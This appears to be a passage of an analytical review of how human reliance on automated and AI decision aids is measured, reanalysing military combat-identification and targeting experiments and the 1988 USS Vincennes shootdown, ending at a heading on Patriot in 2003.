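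Participants answered about 97% of the tones, whichever version they had, and all four groups checked about equally often without a tone. Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to how little participants lost by checking. A two-second look gives up about six minerals for a chance at 100, so answering is worthwhile if more than about 6% of tones are genuine, and in every version more than half were. The participants' response to the tones was therefore probably close to the best available, and a researcher who expected it to vary with the false-alarm rate would have wrongly concluded that their trust had poor resolution.

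### Judging a decision by its outcome

Most experiments with AI advice use a simpler standard than expected loss. They count reliance as appropriate if the person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and argue that it is the wrong standard. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time, following the system when unsure is sensible, but the outcome-graded definition counts it as over-reliance on the rare occasions when the system errs. Two loan applications can also be identical in every detail and receive the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice was appropriate in only one case under this definition, although nobody could have told the two apart.

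They propose strategy-graded reliance instead, which is appropriate when a person follows whichever they should expect to do better, themselves or the aid. This is close to the expected-loss standard with all errors weighted equally. In the well-equipped brigade, about one in 21 unknown vehicles is a friend. If a gunner with no other evidence fires at an unknown that turns out to be a friend, the decision is correct under strategy grading, even though it is a terrible mistake judged by its outcome.

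The expectation also depends on what information the person should have used. Someone who knows only the aid's track record can do no better than always follow it or never follow it. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. A photographer who doesn't know this and leaves the camera on automatic is acting reasonably given what they know. Whether it counts as misuse depends on whether they should have known about the problem.

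### What the measures record

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing definitions. The most common measure was the accuracy of people's final decisions, reported in 16 of the experiments.

Trust questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect, but they record attitudes, which may not predict reliance. In one recent experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust ratings explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed AI advice. Even if ratings predicted this frequency perfectly, they would not show whether people follow advice at the right times. Counts of how often people agree with an aid or switch to its answer have the same limitation.

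A made-up example shows how the other measures differ. An analyst and a classifier disagree about whether each of 200 vehicles is military or civilian, so one of them is always right. The classifier correctly identifies 90 of 100 disputed vehicles in clear weather and 30 of 100 in snow. All errors are equally serious. An analyst who knows only the weather does best by following the classifier in clear weather and ignoring it in snow, which gives 90 + 70 = 160 right answers.

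| Strategy | Labels followed | Correct labels followed | Wrong labels rejected | Right answers | Lost by following too many or too few | Lost by following the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every label | 200 | 100% | 0% | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| Follow half at random | 100 | 50% | 50% | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Follow only in clear weather | 100 | 75% | 87.5% | 160 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst using the random strategy follows as many labels as one using the best strategy. The random analyst disuses the classifier in clear weather and misuses it in snow, and the two errors cancel in the total. The analyst who follows every label relies on the classifier too often overall, but still gets 20 more answers right than the random analyst.

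The percentages of correct labels followed and wrong labels rejected are better measures, because they distinguish the random strategy from the best one. But the best strategy follows only 75% of correct labels and rejects 87.5% of wrong ones, and a reader could take the missing 25% of correct labels as evidence of disuse. The analyst rejects those labels because they occur in snow, where nothing the analyst knows distinguishes correct labels from wrong ones.

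### Does the person already agree with the aid?

Rates of following correct and wrong advice can also mislead if researchers do not know what people would have answered without it. If an analyst would have mistaken a truck for a tank anyway, a classifier that makes the same mistake has not misled them. To account for this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and then let them revise. They exclude every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest.

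- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person ends up with the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer.

Some cases are classified differently depending on the definition. If an analyst and a classifier both mistake a bus for a tank and the analyst then corrects the error, this counts as appropriate reliance under the older definition. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because they think such a correction has more to do with collaboration than with reliance.

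Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a barely significant difference. Relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them). They conclude that participants were good at recognising wrong advice but severely under-relied on correct advice, and that highlighting reduced the under-reliance.

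The figures also suggest that, without highlights, participants mostly kept their own answers whatever the advice was, and showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. Their self-reliance of 71.9% means they followed 28.1% of the wrong advice, and they followed 29.6% of the correct advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measures discrimination as the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, where 1 means no discrimination. The averages above give about 1.05 without the highlights and 1.27 with them, so the highlights may well have helped people discriminate a little.

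It is also doubtful that the participants under-relied on the classifier. It classified 86% of reviews correctly in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews for the experiment so that it classified only half of them correctly. Participants without highlights scored 55.5% before seeing the advice and 53.9% after. By the expected-loss standard, they would have done slightly better by ignoring the classifier, although they had no way to know this.

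The ratio in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* can also fail to reflect differences in accuracy. In the table above, it is 1 both for following every label and for following a random half of them, although following every label gives 20 more right answers. For the best strategy, the ratio is 6.

### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two ways of losing that the last columns of the table show. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person's actual score with three others:

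- The rational baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. In the example it is 120.
- The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information as the person and chooses the better answer each time. Here it is 160.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person does. For someone who follows every label it is 120, and for someone who follows half it is 160.

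Reliance loss is the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, measured as the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark. Discrimination loss is the score lost by following the AI in the wrong cases, measured as the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the baseline and the rational benchmark, here 40, which is the most that combining person and AI could add. The analyst who follows every label has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss, while the one who follows half at random has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 1.5.

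Because both losses are measured in payoff, they still work when some errors are worse than others, as they are for the gunner. They also don't treat harmless departures as serious. If the person and the AI are both guessing, any reliance level between 0% and 100% gives the same score, so a researcher who compared only reliance levels could report a large misuse that did not lower the score.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it too often, but this caused very little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would have done little for these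 participants, who needed help seeing which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

In another of the experiments, also about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together, whatever the participants did. The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested, both as a probability and as a yes or no. Their probabilities did not map uniformly onto their yes-or-no answers, and they did better at giving probabilities. A gunner could likewise correctly estimate the chance that a target is an enemy and still fire at the wrong threshold, and no measure of calibration would detect that failure.

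The framework's weak point is its benchmark. Computing it requires knowing how likely the AI is to be right given everything the person could see, which is hard to estimate when each case is a different text. Guo and colleagues' main estimates treat the experiment's data as the true distribution of cases, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows which answers are right. This overstates what anyone could achieve, and probably overstates discrimination loss most, since some errors are impossible to foresee. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

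Later experiments show why the separation is useful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised a conventional score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But people who saw explanations overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, not significantly different from 40.0% without them. The explanations made people follow advice somewhat more, whether it was right or wrong. If the advice is usually right, that can raise the score even when people are no better at judging it.

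All of these measures need a recommendation that the person can accept or reject. *Offloading Score* (2026) tries to measure reliance in open-ended work such as programming, where there is no single recommendation. It judges whether people relied too much by how well they later understood what they had built. Heavier reliance was only weakly associated with poorer recall (correlation −0.145). A cluster of 11 heavy users remembered the system well, and five of them said they had used the tool to write features they did not know how to write themselves. Whether they relied too much depends on whether the goal is to avoid a bad program or to make sure the programmer understands it.

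Measuring reliance is harder outside the laboratory, because the best measures require the person's own answer before the aid's. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected that first answer and 20 tested novices. An air-defence operator with a minute to decide does not normally write down a first judgement, so the records usually contain only the aid's label and the final decision. Exercises could collect first judgements by delaying the label for a few seconds. But Fok and Weld note that people who see an AI's answer and explanation before forming their own judgement tend to anchor on them, so the delay may make operators rely on the label less than they would in combat.

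## Do people on military tasks rely on aids too much or too little?

Experiments on military tasks have found both too much reliance and too little. One research group found both in separate experiments that used the same kind of photograph. The answer depends partly on what the researchers counted as an error of reliance and on whether people saw the aid's answer before or after giving their own. The participants matter too. Several of the best-known experiments used students, and two of the three recent ones with military samples used officer cadets.

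### Finding camouflaged soldiers

Mary Dzindolet, Linda Pierce and Hall Beck studied reliance for the US Army at about the time the Army was developing question-and-answer devices for gunners. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), they and two colleagues showed 91 college students 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. The students said whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone, while others first saw the answer of an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, depending on the group.

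Students with an aid made errors on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. The researchers counted the first kind of error as misuse, because the student had accepted a wrong answer, and the second as disuse. They concluded that misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

This criterion has odd consequences. Suppose the aid is right on 90% of slides and a student working alone is right on 80%. A student who always follows the aid errs only on the slides where it is wrong. This counts as 100% misuse, although the student makes half as many errors as they would alone. A student who ignores the aid errs on 20% of slides both where it is right and where it is wrong. By this criterion there is no imbalance, although the student makes twice as many errors as they would by following the aid. Any advice that influences people will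 produce more errors where it is wrong than where it is right, so the gap between 27% and 13% shows that the aid influenced the students, but not that it influenced them too much.

A fairer test compares their total errors with what they would have got by following the aid every time. If the two error rates held for each version of the aid, which is a simplification, students with the 90% aid made errors on

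0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 27% = 14.4%

of slides. Following the aid every time would have given them 10%. By the expected-loss standard, with all errors weighted equally, these students relied on the aid too little, and the researchers' criterion called it misuse. With the 60% aid the same sum gives 18.6%, against 40% for following it every time, so those students were right to overrule it often. Whether they still leaned on it too much depends on how well they would have done alone.

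Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found a similar pattern when they compared people with an optimal strategy. They gave 127 participants a general detection task, with and without an aid, and varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. Aided performance always fell short of the optimum, and it fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are the conditions in which an aid is most worth using.

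### Preferring one's own answers

The evidence for disuse is clearer in the soldier-detection studies where students gave their own answers before seeing the aid's. A 2002 paper by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reports three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University. Students judged whether slides showed a soldier, saw the aid's answers, and then chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Although the aid was more accurate, 83% chose their own.

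This measure avoids the problem with the error rates, because one option paid better and most students chose the other. But it doesn't show why. They may have misjudged how well they had done, or they may have known that the aid was better and still preferred to rely on themselves.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and another group of colleagues ran three further experiments with the same kind of slides and found that feedback could make the first problem worse. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

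Here is one way this could happen. Over 200 slides, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes 20 errors, and a student who is right 80% of the time makes 40. If the errors are independent, the student is right and the aid wrong on 16 slides, and the aid is right and the student wrong on 36. Someone who counted the errors would trust the aid. But on some of the 16 slides, the student plainly saw a soldier and the aid missed him, which looks like a stupid mistake. The student's own errors are mostly on slides that seemed hard, so they are easier to excuse.

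The researchers also tried telling students that the aid might err because it responded to human-like shapes, which shadows or vegetation can sometimes form. Students who had this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more after seeing its mistakes, even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it. The explanation therefore reduced disuse of a good aid but encouraged misuse of a poor one. It gave a reason for errors without helping students tell which answers were wrong, and it applied equally well to an aid that failed one time in ten and one that failed four times in ten.

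In *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007), Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce returned to the second possibility, that people know the aid is better and still rely on themselves. They distinguished errors of appraisal, in which operators misjudge which option is better, from errors of intent, in which operators judge correctly but disregard their judgement. Feedback comparing the operator's performance with the aid's can correct only errors of appraisal. They found that this feedback worked better when combined with scenario training that made people think about the choice itself. Trainees who are shown only the aid's test results may therefore still ignore it.

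### What people do with "unknown"

In the soldier-detection task, the aid answered yes or no. The Army's devices for gunners were harder to use because a missing reply meant only that the target was "unknown". Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people could handle such an aid in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Their 24 participants identified targets in a simulated combat task, sometimes unaided and sometimes with an aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable the aid was.

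The researchers measured reliance with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell enemies from friends and how ready they are to call a target an enemy, known as response bias. An aid can affect response bias even if it adds nothing to what the person sees, because an "unknown" from the aid changes the odds that the target is an enemy.

The best response bias follows from the gunner's threshold for firing. As before, *p* is the probability that an "unknown" is an enemy, and *F* and *E* are the costs of hitting a friend and of letting an enemy go. Let *L* be the strength of the visual evidence, meaning how many times likelier the target's appearance is if it is an enemy than if it is a friend. The participant should fire when

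L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / E)

Suppose the two errors are equally bad. If two-thirds of unknowns are enemies, the participant should fire when *L* is above 0.5, even if the target looks somewhat more like a friend than an enemy. If four-fifths are enemies, the threshold falls to 0.25. A participant who uses the same threshold with both aids is relying too little on the more reliable aid, too much on the less reliable one, or both.

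Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias more appropriately than those who did not. Trust in the aid's "unknown" responses was correlated with beliefs about its reliability and with reliance on it, but beliefs and reliance were not correlated with each other. This fits the idea that beliefs affect reliance through trust, although the lack of a correlation in a sample of only 24 people is weak evidence.

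In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) went further by building reliability information into the identification system's display, so that users did not have to remember a figure from a briefing. Participants could use this information to adjust their reliance. Together, the two papers suggest that some of what looks like a bias for or against machines comes from not knowing how reliable they are.

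### A stranger's advice about an aircraft

Recent work has moved from simple detectors to advice from an "AI". The largest such experiment is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

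Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds, without time pressure and with immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, and some of the features were hidden. In all but one of the nine conditions, a team member offered a recommendation after each answer. This team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it.

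In the sample of 9,000, people changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Reliance also varied with what Horowitz and Kahn call AI background, a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off as background increased further. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The experiment provides less evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

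Kahn and colleagues compared the West Point cadets with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations. Of the 529 invited, 236 completed the survey, which earned them a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points.

Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians, in an average of 6.5% of rounds against 11.6%. (A summary table in the same paper gives higher figures, 14% and 23%, with a similar ratio.) Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was not, a significant difference. The civilians' rates were nearly the same in both cases. Neither group treated the AI significantly differently from the human analyst.

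Kahn and colleagues' main figures come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that cadets are less prone than civilians to automation bias and have better calibrated trust in algorithms, but are just as prone to algorithm aversion.

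### Were the cadets better calibrated?

The figures for rejecting right advice cannot mean what they appear to mean. Each participant did five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easy rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The percentages were calculated from 516 and 1,592 rounds, which is roughly all of them. The advice was right in about half of these rounds. Even someone guessing at random would give a wrong first answer and then receive right advice in only about a quarter of rounds, so participants could not have rejected right advice in 44% of them.

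The likely reason is that Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. A cadet who correctly answers "enemy", hears "enemy" from the AI and keeps the answer has not switched, so seems to count as having rejected correct advice. A cadet who is right 77% of the time before any advice and accepts every correction would still appear averse to the algorithm in 0.5 × 77% = 38.5% of rounds. The equal rates for cadets and civilians are therefore no evidence that the groups were equally averse, and the finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups also lacks good support.

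The difference in following wrong advice is more reliable. The 3.9% and 9.0% are also shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. But a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice still predicted that cadets would give up a correct answer less often than civilians, 8.3% of the time compared with 18.2%.

The cadets responded to claims about how well an AI had been tested, but a gullible person would too, so the experiment doesn't show that their trust was better calibrated. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the researchers said about testing, so a perfectly calibrated person would have trusted the well-tested AI and the half-tested one equally, at 50%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for the supposedly well-tested one. They had no way of finding out that the claims were unrelated to the AI's accuracy, and listening to such claims is probably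 a good habit in an army where they are true.

The cadets also had more reason than the civilians to stick to their answers. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, which is close to chance. Suppose a person who is right with probability *a* gets advice that is right half the time. The two disagree either when the person is right and the advice wrong, which has probability *a*/2, or in the reverse case, which has probability (1 − *a*)/2. Given a disagreement, the person is therefore right with probability *a*. On the practice figures, a cadet who switched would have lowered their chance of being right from 77% to 23%, and a civilian from 52% to 48%, so it was reasonable for civilians to be indifferent to the advice. Real rounds were timed and practice rounds weren't, so both groups probably did worse in the real ones, but the cadets had much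 more to lose by switching.

Kahn and colleagues partly addressed this by including practice accuracy in the regression. Cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.39 times those of civilians, and practice accuracy did not predict who followed it. This is evidence against skill explaining the difference, but it isn't decisive. Five practice rounds measure skill crudely. People who are often right at first have better reason to resist wrong advice, but they also more often get wrong advice that contradicts a right answer, and these effects could cancel out.

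The same regression fits poorly with the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer, that West Point's teaching about AI and responsible use of technology made the difference. Neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on overall trust (0.61 against 0.59) but changed their answers about half as often. *Defense One* reported the work under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), but the researchers did not assign anyone to training. They compared people who had been through West Point's programme with people who differed from them in many other ways. Horowitz told *Defense One* that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

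The two groups were also tested at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to students. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little, but they accept that the intervening years explain some of the cadets' higher AI scores. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 43% of them were male, compared with 72% of the cadets. Testing a group of American students in the same term as the cadets would have removed most of these doubts about the comparison at modest cost.

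Automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's original sense could also hardly occur in this design, because participants had to look and answer before any advice appeared. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit, noting that they could not measure errors of omission.

They also call it paradoxical that people commit more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, a pattern that Lyell and Coiera (2016) found in a review of earlier research. By the expected-loss standard, sensible reliance would produce some of this pattern, since people have good reason to check a nearly perfect aid less. People using the more accurate aid may still make fewer errors overall, but counting only how often they follow wrong advice will make that aid look more dangerous.

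### Approving strikes on an AI's recommendation

The largest experiment with military participants, and the one closest to a working targeting system, comes from Israel. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech planned to have military personnel assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts in simulated decisions. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or hesitate to rely on it because of its limitations and unclear accountability.

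*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a reconstruction of the interface and functions of a decision-support system that is in real use for targeting. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the paper's summary, which reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the decision-support system. More detailed information removed the gap, and the study found no evidence of automation bias.

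These results count against the assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. Shereshevsky notes that legal and ethical writers often make this assumption without evidence. He also warns that the findings come from a single study with clear limitations and should be treated with caution.

Willingness to approve a strike does not measure correct reliance. A lower approval rate for the AI's recommendations shows a preference for the human source. It would show disuse, or algorithm aversion in the strict sense, only if the AI's recommendations were at least as good as the human's and the people who refused them should have approved those strikes. When many civilians may die, an officer who wants more evidence from an unfamiliar source before approving a strike could be giving more weight to the risk of wrongly approving one.

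The gap closed when participants had more detail, which makes this reading more plausible. Lee and See's account of trust gives people a reason to care how an aid reached its answer, and an officer who sees only the software's recommendation lacks that information. When the recommendation comes from a human officer, participants may infer it from long experience of how intelligence officers work. If so, some of the aversion was a response to missing information, and supplying it was the right remedy. The team describes the explanations as promoting more thoughtful evaluation.

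But higher approval does not necessarily mean better judgement. In the soldier-detection experiments, an explanation raised reliance on the aid whether or not that reliance was warranted. Testing whether the Israeli participants became more discerning would require including recommendations that were wrong in ways the extra detail could reveal, and seeing whether people rejected those more often.

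The finding about automation bias has a similar limit. It comes from comparing approval of AI and human recommendations in simulated decisions, whereas the fear about rubber-stamping is largely that people who approve a stream of recommendations for weeks will check them less and less. Participants who make only a few decisions, and know that researchers are studying their choices, may well check more carefully. So the experiments are evidence against a general eagerness to believe machines, but they provide much less evidence about fatigue and habit.

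### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied decisions to open fire. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy each played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on foot. The trainees came from all three services, and most were in their third year. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, filmed with role players, and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

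In one series of clips, a stranger in civilian or military clothing came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels on the screen, like those of object-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong. Other clips had no boxes or labels. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the law of armed conflict and the orders.

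Whether a clip had labels, and whether they were right, made no significant difference to the trainees' decisions, but other features did. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees trusted their own eyes, and that both optimists and pessimists about such software wrongly assume people will pay attention to it.

In the series with the gun and the phone, the trainees made the correct choice about 95% of the time, so labels could hardly have improved on that. In the series with the rifle and the camera, the model's estimates for the clearer footage, converted to probabilities, give a correct decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. Trainees apparently shot most of the people carrying cameras. With blurrier footage, the figure for cameras drops to about 14%. A reliable "camera" label would have been very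 useful here, but correct labels still made no detectable difference.

This was probably not disuse, given how unreliable the labels were in the experiment. Right and wrong labels appeared in equal numbers of scenarios, so they indicated what the stranger was holding about as well as a coin toss would. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and suggest this as one reason for the lack of effect. Ignoring the labels was a good choice here, but it would be a serious mistake with a system that was right 95% of the time, and the experiment doesn't show whether trainees would have changed their behaviour for such a system.

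The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of labels in either direction, because the study had 81 people making 12 decisions each and split the data by series and by resolution. Dobos and colleagues call for tests in more complex and stressful simulations, and say their findings do not mean such software will never influence decisions.

### Does it matter which comes first?

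The two main soldier-detection results suggest that reliance on an aid depends on whether people see its advice before or after making their own judgement. Students who saw the aid's answer first let it influence them, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, while those who answered first mostly preferred their own answers. People also answered first in the aircraft experiments, and both civilians and cadets rarely changed their minds.

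This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied the order while keeping everything else the same. The soldier-detection studies also measured different things. The 2001 experiment counted errors on each slide, while the 83% comes from a single choice about whose answers should earn a reward. A student could easily be swayed by the aid on difficult slides and still think they had done better than it overall.

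Still, there are good reasons to expect that it matters whether people see the aid's answer before or after they look for themselves. A student who reads "no soldier" before looking at a slide may stop searching sooner, which is automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's sense. A student who has already found a soldier has their own evidence against the aid's answer, and would have to admit a mistake to follow it. The aircraft experiments also reminded participants of their first answer, which probably made them more reluctant to follow the aid.

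Seeing the machine's answer before deciding cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the Australian simulation, the labels were on the screen while trainees were deciding, and they had no detectable influence. The Israeli participants were also given a recommendation to judge, and were warier when it came from the machine. The warning about errors in the Australian study, or the lives at stake in the Israeli one, might be enough to cancel the influence of seeing the machine's answer first.

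If order does matter, laboratory results probably understate over-reliance on military consoles. An air-defence operator sees the label at the same time as the aircraft, or before looking closely at it, and may be tempted to skip making an independent judgement. Participants in the aircraft experiments had already made one, so their low rates of switching would then be a poor guide to the operator's behaviour.

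A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give soldiers an aid of known reliability, randomly assign half of them to answer before seeing its advice, and compare both groups' final decisions with the best possible decisions given the same information. Warning half of each group that the aid can be wrong would show whether the Australian result came from the warning. The aid should be right much more than half the time, since otherwise soldiers would be right to ignore it and the experiment could not detect disuse.

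## How well do the categories explain real military errors?

In the experiments, researchers knew how often the aid was right because they had set it up. After a real shootdown or mistaken strike, investigators have a single event, incomplete records and witnesses who know how it ended. Writers on military AI still cite a few well-known disasters as examples of misuse or disuse, but the labels often fit the facts badly.

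### USS Vincennes, 1988

While fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed its sensor data to the crew. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. If so, this would be a clear case of disuse.

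The official inquiry contradicts this account. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data, but had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, so the crew had no "airliner" output to reject. The labels on the screens came from people. One operator marked the contact "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, and another later tagged it on a large screen as an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew.

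Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing steadily and its transponder replying in Mode III, which civil aircraft use. Both facts fitted an airliner, but neither was conclusive. Iranian military aircraft also transmitted Mode III, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, and Crowe noted that an attacker might do so as camouflage.

The F-14 label seems to have come from trusting a machine too much. The ship's identification supervisor used a separate device to query transponders, and it showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The device did not follow a moving aircraft automatically. The supervisor had set its range to cover Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield the airliner had just left, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis system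 never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

How much weight the reply deserved depends on how often the device picked up the wrong aircraft. Suppose the crew thought there was a one-in-five chance that the contact was an F-14, and that an F-14 would produce this reply 90% of the time. If an airliner's track picked up a stray military reply 2% of the time, the reply would raise the chance of an F-14 to 92%. If this happened 20% of the time near a busy military airfield, the reply would raise it only to 53%. A crew that assumed a 2% rate when the true rate was 20% would be misusing the device in Lee and See's sense, by unknowingly violating an assumption.

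### Nobody checked the altitude

The case for disuse is stronger for altitude. In the last minute or so, the ship's tactical information coordinator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when the recorded data showed it climbing. His own console would also have shown it climbing. The captain's senior air-defence adviser passed the report on to the captain without checking it. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the adviser could have seen the error with a quick look at the console in front of him.

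The adviser did neglect accurate automated data, but distrust of automation does not explain why. He testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Those people presumably thought they were reporting what the radar showed. Two military medical specialists suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" could explain the coordinator's mistake. Once he was sure the aircraft was an attacking F-14, his mind may have rejected data that did not fit.

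*The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines another explanation, that the system swapped the track numbers of two aircraft. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, and its number later changed to 4131. The U.S. Department of Defense's timeline shows that when one operator then called up 4474, his console gave the data of an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two other operators remembered the airliner flying at about 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed was around 380, which suggests that the swap may have misled them. But the other aircraft was then at 11,900 feet, and the system dropped its number forty seconds later, so it would have had to descend very fast to reach about 7,800 feet, the altitude several of the crew remembered. If the swap did mislead them, the crew relied on accurate data about the wrong aircraft,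 and the main fault lay in how the system handled the change of number.

Display design also played a part. The captain was watching the gunboats on large screens that could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him about the air threat. Crowe recommended finding a way to show on these screens whether a contact was climbing or descending. Designers who leave out information that a commander needs to decide whether to fire come close to what Parasuraman and Riley call "abuse", although their term is about which functions to automate.

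Crowe doubted that any of these errors decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought the crew would probably have done the same. The rules had also changed after the 1987 attack on another American ship, the *Stark*, and now stressed that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. The Navy had in effect lowered the gunner's threshold by giving more weight to the harm of letting an attacker through. If Crowe was right, better calibrated trust in Aegis might not have saved the airliner, because the default label and the rules of engagement already pointed towards firing.

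### Patriot, 2003

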